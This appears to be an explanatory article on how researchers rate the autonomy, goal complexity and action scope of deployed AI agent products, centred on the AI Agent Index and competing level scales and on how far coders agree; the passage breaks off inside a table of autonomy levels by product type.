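# Expert ratings of agency in deployed AI systems and how far coders agree on them

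## What is an agency rating, and why rate products rather than models?

An agency rating is a level or score for how independently an AI system acts and how complex its goals are. Researchers began rating real products in the mid-2020s, as companies started to sell software, usually called AI agents, in which a language model answers questions and also carries out tasks such as browsing websites, editing files and updating a firm's customer records. Rating schemes are mostly based on how much an agent does without a person's input (autonomy), how far it breaks a broad objective into subgoals and pursues them over many steps (goal complexity), and what it can change in its environment (action scope).

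Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical case. It runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and it can edit files and run commands on the user's machine. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a public database of 30 agents, rated it L1 to L4 on a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). At L1 the user directs the work and the agent helps on request, and at L5 the user can only watch or switch the agent off. Claude Code covers most of that scale because its settings change how it works. In plan mode it behaves much like a simple chatbot. With auto-approve on, it can plan and take a series of steps, using different tools, without asking permission.

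The people who assign such levels are called coders. For the Index, they were seven of its authors, who divided the work by expertise. One of them, Kevin Feng, had helped write the autonomy scale. Their rubric, the written rules for which evidence earns which level, consisted of the L1 to L5 definitions and an annotation guide. They relied on public documents, demonstration videos and what they could see in a product's interface. They ran no experiments, so this is a documentation-based rating. The explanations are also brief. For example, the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page gives a few lines of description for "L1-L4" and no link to a source, although it links sources for many other fields.

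### Why the unit is a product

A language model by itself takes in text or images and returns an output. Whether that output leads to an action depends on the software around the model, which determines the tools the model can call, the permissions it has and when a person can step in. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rates ten applications from their source code, all of which use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. A single AutoGen parameter sets whether an agent seeks human input after every step, only when a run is due to end, or never. By changing that parameter, a developer can change the product's autonomy without changing the model.

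Products that run on OpenAI's models can receive very different agency ratings. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT, a chat assistant, at L1 to L3 and ChatGPT Agent, which works in a virtual browser and terminal, at L2 to L4. They rate HubSpot's Breeze Agents, a business tool that supports only OpenAI models, at L1 to L3 while a customer is designing a workflow and at L5 once the workflow runs on automatic triggers. The comparison is a little loose because the three products may not use the same OpenAI model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give a stricter but hypothetical comparison in which the model, tools, environment and user's request stay the same, and they describe how a developer could build the agent at each of the five levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), who consider the scope of an agent's actions, likewise write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the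 profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools.

A report on a model leaves out the tools and approval steps that a particular product adds, and Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on model-only documents risk false assurance. Rating models would still have some advantages. Nearly all the products in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this could make evaluation simpler, because evaluators would have only a handful of models to study. A flaw in one model may also affect every product built on it.

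Even a product is a coarse unit to rate. A rating of L1 to L4 excludes only one of the five levels, and predicting how Claude Code will behave in a particular office requires knowing the settings, tools and permissions it runs with there. Index entries do not always separate these configurations. For the first edition, which covered 67 systems, Casper, Bailey and colleagues explain in *Further Details* that they grouped different configurations of a product under one entry, including versions that ran on models from rival companies. The problem is greater for business platforms, because customers build part of the system themselves. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but its customers can set up background workflows that run without approval.

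### Where the dimensions come from

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even leading companies differ, with OpenAI stressing the ability to accomplish tasks independently and Anthropic stressing a model's direction of its own processes and tool use. One way around the problem is to ask how agentic a system is rather than whether it is an agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, and later rating schemes draw substantially on their work.

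Chan and colleagues named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, or making predictions over a long horizon. They give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the relevant papers, reads them and writes up the results. A more agentic system would take the topic and do the searching and compiling itself, without the user needing, or perhaps being able, to say which papers mattered.

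Chan and colleagues described these characteristics to help anticipate harms. They wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, while insisting that people remain responsible for the results. They treated each characteristic as a matter of degree and set no thresholds, so a coder could not have used their list as a rubric. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used the four characteristics to decide which systems to include in its first edition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed a different four (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and divided each into grades. A later edition, the 2025 Index, draws on both papers, and its entry criteria are autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality.

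Papers differ on how autonomy relates to agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one component of agency. Chan and colleagues thought the word "autonomy" conflated things they wanted to keep apart, and gave the example of factory robots, many of which work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. On their account, such robots are autonomous but have no agency. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also separate the two. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An "autonomy level" and an "agency score" may therefore refer to different properties, and readers need to check whose definition each one uses.

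The idea of numbered levels is much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. The best-known descendant is the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) scale for driving automation, which has six levels, from no automation to a car that needs no driver under any conditions. Cihon and colleagues summarise the driving levels as depending on how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the driving and how far a human serves as the fallback; scales for medical robots and aircraft use similar distinctions. Agent researchers adopted both the numbered levels and the habit of defining them by what is left for the human to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted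 the six driving levels into six levels of agent autonomy, while *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) matches coding tools to cars level by level, so that autocomplete corresponds to cruise control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang borrowed a definition of autonomy from robotics, as the ability to operate without a human operator for a long time. The analogy with driving is limited because driving is one task, while a general-purpose agent may do tasks as different as summarising a document and making purchases.

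### Agency, capability and safety

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, also criticise driving-style scales because they tend to merge what a system can do with what its owner lets it do. Capability is how well a system performs a task. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can work alone if the job is simple and well defined. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, compare this to employment, where a member of staff may be able to do something but still need a signature first. They rate capability and allowed autonomy on separate five-level scales, and describe a data engineering agent at the company that scored high on capability but that they deliberately held to a lower level of autonomy.

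In practice the two are hard to separate. To meet the 2025 Index's standard for goal complexity, an agent must be "reliably capable of at least three autonomous tool calls", which is partly a test of skill. Feng, McDonald and Zhang present autonomy as a design decision, but their proposed test for it also depends on performance. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated L5. Otherwise, the evaluator adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes, and the amount of help needed determines the level. Under that procedure, a better model could raise a product's level even if nobody changed the product's design.

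An agency rating is also not a safety score. Staufer and colleagues remark that more autonomy is not necessarily better. It is not necessarily worse either, because an L5 agent inside a sealed simulation may be able to do less damage than an L3 agent with access to a company's live database. Transparency scores are a separate measure of how much a developer publishes. Claude Code reaches L4 and was the only product in the Index with information in all eight safety fields, while Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, is rated L4 to L5, and the coders found no safety evaluations specific to it.

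### Who wants the ratings

Companies have the most immediate use for agency ratings because they must decide which agents to allow on their own systems. In Zheng and colleagues' proposed procedure, reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which limits the autonomy it may have. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given level of autonomy. If the risk remains unacceptable at the lowest level, where a person starts every task manually, the application goes back for redesign. The TrustX framework uses the L1 to L5 scale for a similar purpose and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

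Regulators could use ratings to set rules in proportion to an agent's agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, rules would apply identical standards to very different agents, burdening some needlessly and leaving dangerous gaps around others. Cihon and colleagues add that measuring autonomy could help to allocate liability between developers and users. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that a government agency or independent evaluator test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would apply to a specified model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, reports that the first Index was meant to help auditors choose the scope and focus of their evaluations. Researchers want a baseline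 for tracking changes in the market.

### Agreement and correctness

If a company can decide whether to deploy an agent based on its level, it matters whether another reviewer would have chosen the same level. Zheng and colleagues require of their own scheme that its criteria should lead different reviewers to consistent conclusions about similar systems. This consistency is called inter-rater reliability, which is how far coders who work independently give the same systems the same ratings. It doesn't guarantee validity, which is whether the ratings are right, because coders can agree by making the same mistake. If two coders give one configuration different levels on a scale that allows a single answer, at least one of them is wrong.

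Coders who depend on what developers publish can agree and still be wrong. Many websites carry a file called robots.txt, which tells automated visitors what they may fetch. Anthropic states that its web crawlers respect these files, and the Index entry for Claude Code records that statement. The entry also records outside reports of heavy crawling that, in some cases, appeared to ignore a site owner's wishes until new rules had taken effect. Two coders who read only Anthropic's documentation would both have written "complies", in perfect agreement. If the outside reports are accurate, both would have been wrong about those cases, and adding a third coder with the same documents would only have made their answer seem more reliable.

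A rubric can also mislead coders who have all the facts. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks approval after every mouse click. A rule that counts requests for approval would lead every coder to rate the clicking agent as less autonomous. Cihon and colleagues suspect that the answer depends on what kind of action each approval is for, which agreement about the count would not reveal.

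## How do rubrics turn autonomy, goal complexity and action scope into levels?

Coders cannot observe autonomy or goal complexity directly, so a rubric ties each level to something they can look for, such as a button that lets the user take over or a tool that can spend money. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades autonomy alone, by the role an agent leaves to its user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use separate scales for autonomy, efficacy (an agent's power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses eight scales and applies them to robots and older rule-based systems as well as agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the German think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, combines several properties in one five-level scale.

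### Autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang name their levels after the user's role: operator at L1, collaborator at L2, consultant at L3, approver at L4 and observer at L5. They illustrate all five with one imaginary agent that can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer's graphical interface. Its user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

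At L1, the user does the planning. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine and code completions when the user opens a code editor, but it acts on a suggestion only after the user accepts it. An agent reaches L2 when it can work on its own tasks while the user works on others. It drafts a plan that the user can edit directly, and the two divide the work. For example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.

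That direct control may disappear at L3. The agent leads planning and execution, and the user influences it by sending messages or commenting on its work. It still asks for the user's knowledge and preferences, such as which areas of the literature to explore further. An L4 agent displays its plan but does not wait for feedback, and it contacts the user only when it hits a blocker, such as a failure it cannot resolve, a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. An L3 agent may ask the user what the final report should be like, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. At L5 the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot give input or change the agent's course.

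These five versions of the agent differ only in the developer's choices about the interaction, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang conclude that developers can choose a level to suit the work and need not raise it whenever the model improves. They recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work, where someone must answer for the result, and L2 where users want to build a skill, such as speaking a foreign language. L4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with closed simulations as a possible exception.

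Their argument works better for limiting autonomy than for raising it. A developer can always add approval steps to a capable agent. A weak agent with no approval steps is L5 by design, but if it fails at most of its tasks, their proposed test would place it below L5, because the test sets the level by how much help an agent needs. A coder who reads the documentation and an evaluator who runs the tasks could therefore both apply the scheme properly and assign different levels.

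Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. That control usually comes from a principal, the person or people the system acts for. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single automated task, with everything else under direct oversight. At A.2 it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it otherwise. At A.5 it does everything without oversight or control.

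This scale measures both how many tasks a system can do and how much supervision it needs, which can vary independently. A program that does one job with no supervision fits the wording of A.1, and it also fits A.5 if "all tasks" means all of the program's own tasks.

Porter and colleagues instead criticise the scale for merging freedom from intervention with freedom from oversight. A system may need little help and still require close monitoring, perhaps because the law demands it. INSYTE therefore rates each on its own scale from 0 to 5. On the intervention scale, a level 1 system needs frequent intervention to function adequately, a level 2 system needs occasional intervention to function optimally, and a level 5 system needs none in any context its makers intend it for. On the oversight scale, people monitor a level 0 system constantly, assess a level 3 system at the end of each mission,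 and audit a level 5 system only after an accident or incident. Some neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. Level 3 on the intervention scale allows "minimal" intervention for extended operation and level 4 allows "occasional" intervention, and it is not obvious which is less.

### Goal complexity and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a maze, which gets harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more actions to perform in parallel. A system at GC.0 has no goal. At GC.1 an agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, and at GC.2 it pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions. At GC.3 it breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues those fairly directly. At GC.4 it must balance many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves, and put them in the right order. At GC.5 it can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret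 underspecified objectives.

The boundary between GC.2 and GC.3 depends on whether a coder sees a long sequence of actions or a set of subgoals, and many tasks fit both descriptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss several ways to make the scale more exact. One is to measure the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, using typical human effort as the baseline. Another is to use complexity classes, which group problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. That would not settle every boundary, because they associate both GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find.

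INSYTE's nearest equivalent is depth of functionality, which depends on how many subtasks a job involves and how complex they are. Level 1 covers a few routine subtasks, typically fewer than five. Level 2 covers a few complex subtasks or many routine ones, level 3 a large mixture of the two, level 4 many that are mostly complex, and level 5 many that are very complex. A subtask is complex if its steps interact and either require new planning or depend on context. Coders can count subtasks, but the count depends on how finely they divide the work, since logging in to a website could be one subtask or three.

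Generality is the breadth of an agent's abilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale starts at G.0, for systems that cannot perform a task in any domain. A G.1 agent has mastered one task, such as a game, and a G.2 agent has mastered a set of closely related tasks. A G.3 agent works across domains that call for different kinds of thinking, a G.4 agent works across most areas of human cognitive work, and a G.5 agent works across all of them.

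### Action scope

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale is the closest of the four to action scope. A coder rates the impact the agent can have within its environment as none (it only observes), constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The coder also classifies the environment as simulated, mediated (the agent affects the real world only through human intermediaries) or physical, and looks up the combination in a matrix to find the level.

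The matrix amounts to adding points for impact and environment. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count for 1, 2 and 3 points. A simulated environment adds nothing, a mediated one adds 1 and a physical one adds 2. An agent that only observes scores E.0 in every environment. A score of E.3 can therefore describe an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation, one with intermediate impact through human intermediaries, or a robot with constrained impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic and say that its weightings may need adjusting for particular uses.

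For the impact judgment, they suggest empowerment as a possible measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and represents an agent's theoretical ability to influence its environment. Values below 0.33 would count as constrained impact, values from 0.33 up to 0.67 as intermediate, and anything higher as comprehensive. They do not calculate it for any real system. Doing so for an agent on the open web would require a model of how each available action changes what the agent can observe afterwards, which no coder could get from product documentation.

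INSYTE has two environmental scales. One measures how many types of thing the environment contains and how much they interact, and the other measures how often, how fast and how much the environment changes. Both describe the setting in which a system works, not what the system can do to it. A program that monitors prices, news and traders' behaviour across many fast-moving markets, but takes no action, could score near the top on both and still be E.0 under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. Soder and colleagues come closer to action scope by considering an agent's access to tools, distinguishing a closed system, access to limited domains and an open environment such as the whole web.

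### Profiles of whole systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine their four scales into an "agentic profile". They profile four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| Scale | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
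| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

Reducing each system's profile to one number would lose information. Waymo ranks above Claude on autonomy and efficacy but below it on generality, and AlphaGo has the same autonomy as Claude but far less effect on the world.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these profiles as illustrations of the method. They chose the levels themselves and did not test whether other coders would choose the same ones. In some cases they could easily have chosen differently. They rate AlphaGo E.1 because the rules of Go limit what it can affect, but they also credit it with complete mastery of its domain, which might suggest E.3, the level for comprehensive impact in a simulation. They give ChatGPT-3.5 GC.3, the level for breaking a complex goal into subgoals, although they write that it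 lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are sufficiently complex.

An INSYTE profile has eight values, which a user plots on a radar chart. Each value has six possible levels, so more than 1.6 million profiles are possible. Sixteen researchers and practitioners, half of them from healthcare, tried the framework in two rounds. Each applied it to a system such as a medical robot, a robotaxi or an air traffic control tool. In the first round, four of the seven participants found the process acceptably easy, counting anyone who said it took "some effort". Porter and colleagues then clarified the wording and added examples, and all nine participants in the second round found the process acceptably easy by the same measure.

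In their comments, participants found independence from intervention especially easy to apply, but breadth and depth of functionality took more thought, and some people struggled to choose between levels 2 and 3. One participant asked whether the user of a clinical decision tool was part of the system. Another found adaptiveness hard to rate because it becomes evident only after a system has faced unexpected situations in operation. The questionnaire covered ease of use and usefulness, so it cannot show whether two people would give the same system the same levels.

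Soder and colleagues give each agent a single level because their scale has one purpose, to help courts and insurers decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. They model their approach on British law for automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car drives itself. They assign levels by considering how general an agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and which tools it can access. Agents at levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under substantial supervision, and those at level 5 decide and act with minimal human intervention. The brief is less clear about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift towards developers at that level, but a later passage describes users as "in charge" up to and including level 3. Soder and colleagues acknowledge that putting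 the levels into practice remains a key challenge.

### Grading a travel agent

A user asks a hypothetical AI agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel, within a budget. The agent opens travel sites in a browser, compares the options, fills in the passenger's details, and stops to ask for approval before paying. For the most relevant scales, the table gives the level that best fits this description and another that a careful coder could defend.

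| Scale | Best fit | Also defensible |
|---|---|---|
| User's role, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | L4 | L3, if the agent also asks which flights the user prefers |
| Autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | A.4, if bookings within a set limit need no approval |
| Efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | E.3 | E.2 or E.4, depending on the environment and the impact |
| Goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | GC.3 | GC.2 or GC.4 |
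| Generality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.2 | G.3, if the agent also does unrelated work on the web |
| Independence from intervention, Porter and colleagues | 2 | 1, because no booking goes through without approval |
| Independence from oversight, Porter and colleagues | 2 | 3, if the user checks only the finished booking |
| Depth, Porter and colleagues | 3 | 2, if the coder counts fewer subtasks |
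| Autonomy level, Soder and colleagues | 4 | 3 |

The agent fits L4 on the user's role because it contacts the user only when a consequential action needs approval. A button that lets the user take over the browser would point to L2, since direct takeover is characteristic of that level. In a footnote, Feng, McDonald and Zhang class OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, as L2 but give no reason.

Efficacy is the hardest grade to assign. The agent works on real websites, so its environment is not simulated, and it handles no tangible objects, so its environment is not physical in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense. A mediated environment requires a human intermediary, and the only candidate is the user who approves the payment. If that user counts, the grade is E.2 for constrained impact or E.3 for intermediate impact. If the developer then removed the approval step, the agent would no longer fit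 the mediated category, even though its tools and the websites were the same. A decision about autonomy can therefore change the efficacy grade. The best precedent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with browser control, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place at E.3 because they judge that it acts mainly through a mediated environment but can sometimes act more directly.

The published profiles suggest different goal complexity levels for the travel agent. AlphaGo receives GC.2 because it pursues one goal, winning, through a complex sequence of moves. The travel agent likewise pursues one goal, a completed booking. Waymo receives GC.4 because it pursues safe arrival while managing route planning, obstacles and traffic rules. The travel agent also has to balance several factors, including price, flight times and hotel location, and the hotel dates depend on the flights. Rating the travel agent GC.3 is a compromise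 between the two analogies.

The remaining INSYTE scales describe the setting and the underlying technology more than this product's behaviour. The open web would score 5 for diversity and probably 4 or 5 for dynamism, because fares and availability change quickly. Breadth would be about 2, because the product handles only a few types of task. Adaptiveness is hard to grade from a description. Underspecification, which measures how much the system learned from data rather than from explicit rules, would be about 4 because of the language model. Most other agents built on language models would score about the same, so this scale would do little to distinguish them.

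Soder and colleagues mention transaction sign-off as a possible check on level 4 agents, but elsewhere give payment approval as an example of a control point that level 3 or 4 agents might have. Whether a travel-booking agent is rated level 3 or level 4 could affect who pays for a mistaken booking. One passage treats users as in charge up to level 3. By that account, a level 3 rating would leave the liability with the traveller, while a level 4 rating would move some of it to the developer.

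### Where the wording leaves a choice

If the travel agent has an optional setting that pays automatically for anything under €200, a coder has to decide whether to rate the default or the most permissive setting. The certificates that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose set a maximum level, which suggests rating the most permissive setting they cover. Porter and colleagues tell users to rate a system as its makers intend it to be deployed, and their online worksheet can chart several variants separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a change in deployment can alter a profile but do not say which deployment to rate. Even an agent that pays for everything automatically might not reach L5. The user cannot give input at L5, so an agent that never asks for anything but still accepts messages falls between L4 and L5.

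A coder may also have to choose between one level and a range. During one booking, the agent might ask about preferred airlines (L3 behaviour) and then work alone until payment (L4 behaviour). Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe each level as a consistent style of interaction and give no rule for combining stages, so one coder could report the highest level, another the lowest and another "L3 to L4". Coders cannot settle such cases for current products from the example systems in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, because those examples reflect public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

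Approvals are harder to rate. Under the user-role scheme, the level depends on the kind of contact between user and agent, and the amount hardly matters. If the travel agent needed approval for every click, its user would still only be approving and would have no say in the plan, so a literal reading keeps it at L4. On INSYTE's scale for independence from intervention, frequency matters a great deal, and the same agent would drop to level 1 or even 0. But INSYTE does not define "frequent", so one approval per booking could be rated as rare if the coder counts clicks, or as constant if the coder counts purchases. Feng, McDonald and Zhang doubt that reading source code, as Cihon and colleagues do, is enough to settle a level, because code does not capture the nature of the interaction between user and agent. They also admit that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential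 enough to need approval, a difficulty that coders share.

The goal complexity scale is unclear about who forms the goal. Levels GC.1 to GC.4 describe how an agent pursues a goal, while GC.5 adds the ability to generate its own goals. No level describes an agent that forms a very simple goal by itself, such as deciding to watch for cheaper fares. Porter and colleagues point out that interpreting underspecified objectives also appears only at GC.5. Yet an ordinary travel agent has to interpret underspecified requests such as "find me a nice hotel". A coder who took that criterion literally could argue that the agent has one of the abilities of the highest level but lacks most of the others.

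An agent's level also depends on who counts as a user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define a user as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI system. If a general assistant passed the Lisbon trip to the travel agent and approved the payment itself, the travel agent would still be L4, although no person had approved anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also allow control to come from another AI system in some cases. INSYTE's scales refer specifically to human intervention and human monitoring, so the travel agent would rate higher on those scales.

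### Which dimension has the firmest tests

Action scope has the most reliable observable tests, provided coders record it as a list of tools and permissions. Coders can answer yes or no to whether an agent can submit a payment, send an email or delete a file, often from documentation, and can check the answer with a short trial. Converting these answers into an efficacy grade is less reliable because coders must judge how large and lasting the effects are. Lassiter and Bent describe more exact measures of tool use, but these measure skill rather than scope. The Tool Dexterity Index, for example, gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool and subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool. It divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools, so an agent whose only tool is a calculator could score well.

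Many of the signs that separate autonomy levels L1 to L5 are visible features of a product, such as an editable plan, a takeover button or a request for approval. Consistent with this, INSYTE's participants reported that independence from intervention was especially easy to apply, although that doesn't guarantee that they agreed on the ratings. Most of the uncertainty about autonomy concerns which configuration to rate and how to summarise mixed behaviour. Clearer instructions could remove much of this uncertainty without changing the levels.

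Goal complexity depends most on the coder's judgment. No observable feature, such as a button or a permission, marks where a sequence of steps becomes a set of subgoals, so the number of subgoals depends on how the coder describes the task. Two coders could watch the travel agent make the same booking and agree about every click, but disagree about whether it had pursued one goal or several. Measuring the length of the tasks an agent can complete would be more objective, but it requires running the agent, and coders who work from documentation do not do that.

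## How does the AI Agent Index rate products, and what did it find?

The AI Agent Index has had two editions, and only the second uses the L1 to L5 scale, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang published four months after the first edition. For the first, Casper and colleagues searched websites, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists between August 2024 and January 2025. They left out bare language models and most frameworks for building agents, and found 67 systems that met criteria taken from Chan and colleagues. Most specialised in writing software or operating a computer, and the rest included research tools and robots. About half had come out in the second half of 2024. Each entry covered the system's components, uses and risk management.

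Staufer and colleagues released the 2025 edition in February 2026 and later published it in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It covers fewer products in more depth, with 45 fields on each of 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Four fields record how prominent the product and its developer are. The other 41 describe the product, including its price and safety tests, and only one of those is an agency rating.

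### Choosing the products

Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the most significant agents available, specifying systems that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". They compared the list with the first edition, a Princeton leaderboard and an online directory of more than 600 agents, and they consulted two experts on the Chinese market. They coded ambiguous candidates in full before deciding whether to include them.

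Every product had to meet four agency criteria. The table gives the working test for each criterion and what the finished entry records about that property.

| Criterion | Working test for entry | What the entry records |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least L2 | A level or range from L1 to L5, with a short explanation |
| Goal complexity | At least three autonomous tool calls, starting from a high-level request | No grade |
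| Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer and a choice of tools | A description in words |
| Generality | Copes with underspecified instructions and adapts to related tasks | No grade |

Autonomy is therefore the only one of the four that the Index grades. For goal complexity, a product just has to meet a minimum level to be included. An agent that makes three tool calls (requests to other software, such as web searches) and writes a summary can pass the same test as one that works on a project for hours, so the Index doesn't show which of two products pursues more complex goals. The coding instructions for the rating field contain only the definitions of L1 to L5, even though the field is named "Autonomy level and planning depth".

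The Index describes action scope in a few words. The entry for Claude Code is "File system, bash commands, MCP". Bash commands are typed instructions to the operating system, and MCP (Model Context Protocol) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. The entry for Comet is "Actions in the browser". The coding instructions also require details such as which tools have write access and whether the agent can affect the real world without approval. The Comet entry includes neither, although Perplexity advertises the product for ordering groceries and planning holidays.

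Staufer and colleagues use these descriptions to compare types of product. Eight of the 13 business platforms can update customer records or use similar connections, four products edit files and run terminal commands, and all five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages. These counts show which kinds of action are common, but not how much damage a mistaken action could do or whether anyone could reverse it.

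ChatGPT's inclusion in the AI Agent Index shows how loosely the entry criteria can apply. The *ChatGPT* entry gives the product's action space as text and images returned to the user, which is hard to reconcile with the index's requirement for write access. The entry also records MCP support, so ChatGPT may have qualified through its outside connections. Its autonomy rating is L1 to L2, and only L2 meets the threshold. Staufer and colleagues treat L2 as equivalent to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, at which a system does most tasks independently. That is a demanding standard for a product whose coder wrote that the user plans any complex task. Outsiders cannot retrace the decision, because the four fields about entry cover popularity and company size, and no field records how a product passed the agency criteria.

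Products also had to meet at least one test of impact. A product qualified if it had 10,000 online searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups, or had signed certain safety commitments. Claude Code would have met any of these tests. A little-used product from a large company could qualify on the company's value alone.

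Finally, a product had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and general-purpose. The last condition ruled out GitHub Copilot, which only writes code, while Claude Code qualified because it can do other work by writing code. The coding agents Cursor and Devin were among the 95 candidates but not the final 30. The results therefore apply only to prominent general-purpose agents that had already passed a test for autonomy, not to AI products in general or to specialist agents.

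### How the coders worked

Staufer and colleagues first refined their coding instructions through calibration exercises. The seven coders then divided the work mainly by field, each covering certain categories of information across the products. If one person rates the autonomy of every product, the ratings are easier to compare because they all use the same reading of L3, but an unusual reading would affect every rating. The division by field was not complete, since one coder, Yawen Duan, led the work on Chinese products.

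The instructions told coders to link their sources, note default settings and explain any educated guesses. Coders wrote "None found" when they were confident that no public information existed, and "UNSURE" when they thought it might exist. For open-source products, they read the documentation but not the code.

Some platforms let customers build their own agents, and a single platform can produce both a cautious assistant and a fully automatic workflow. For these platforms, coders were therefore to rate the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. This makes platforms easier to compare, but a rating may describe an agent that few customers have built.

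At least one other coder reviewed each annotation, and the team settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields by discussion. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then checked the annotations using web search. For each field of each product, the model looked for primary sources, wrote its own version of the annotation, rated its confidence as high, medium or low, and noted any disagreement with the original. A human coder compared the two versions and decided whether to change anything.

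The model's instructions included the human annotation, so this was not an independent second rating. The check was a sensible way to catch a wrong release date or an overlooked help page, but it was probably less useful for judgments such as L3 or L4, where the model may produce reasons to support the answer it was given. The companies then had four weeks to suggest corrections, but few sent substantive comments.

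It is less clear how far the coders tried the products themselves. The instructions recommend analysing each product through "demo videos, secondary sources, and testing", but both the instructions and the paper's main text state that the coders conducted no experiments. Most likely, coders could open an account and explore a product but did not run planned trials. The coder for Comet, for example, wrote that they had not "run into scenarios where it asks for user approval", which suggests they had used it. Such informal use is better evidence than a marketing page, but the entry does not record how many tasks the coder tried or what they were, so others cannot repeat them.

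### Autonomy by type of product

The Index sorts its products by main use into 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. The browser group also includes agents that operate a whole phone or computer. Enterprise platforms are tools businesses use to build and run automated workflows.

| Type of product | Autonomy | Examples that Staufer and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | L1 to L3 | Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT |
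| Browser | L4 to L5 | Comet and Browser Use |
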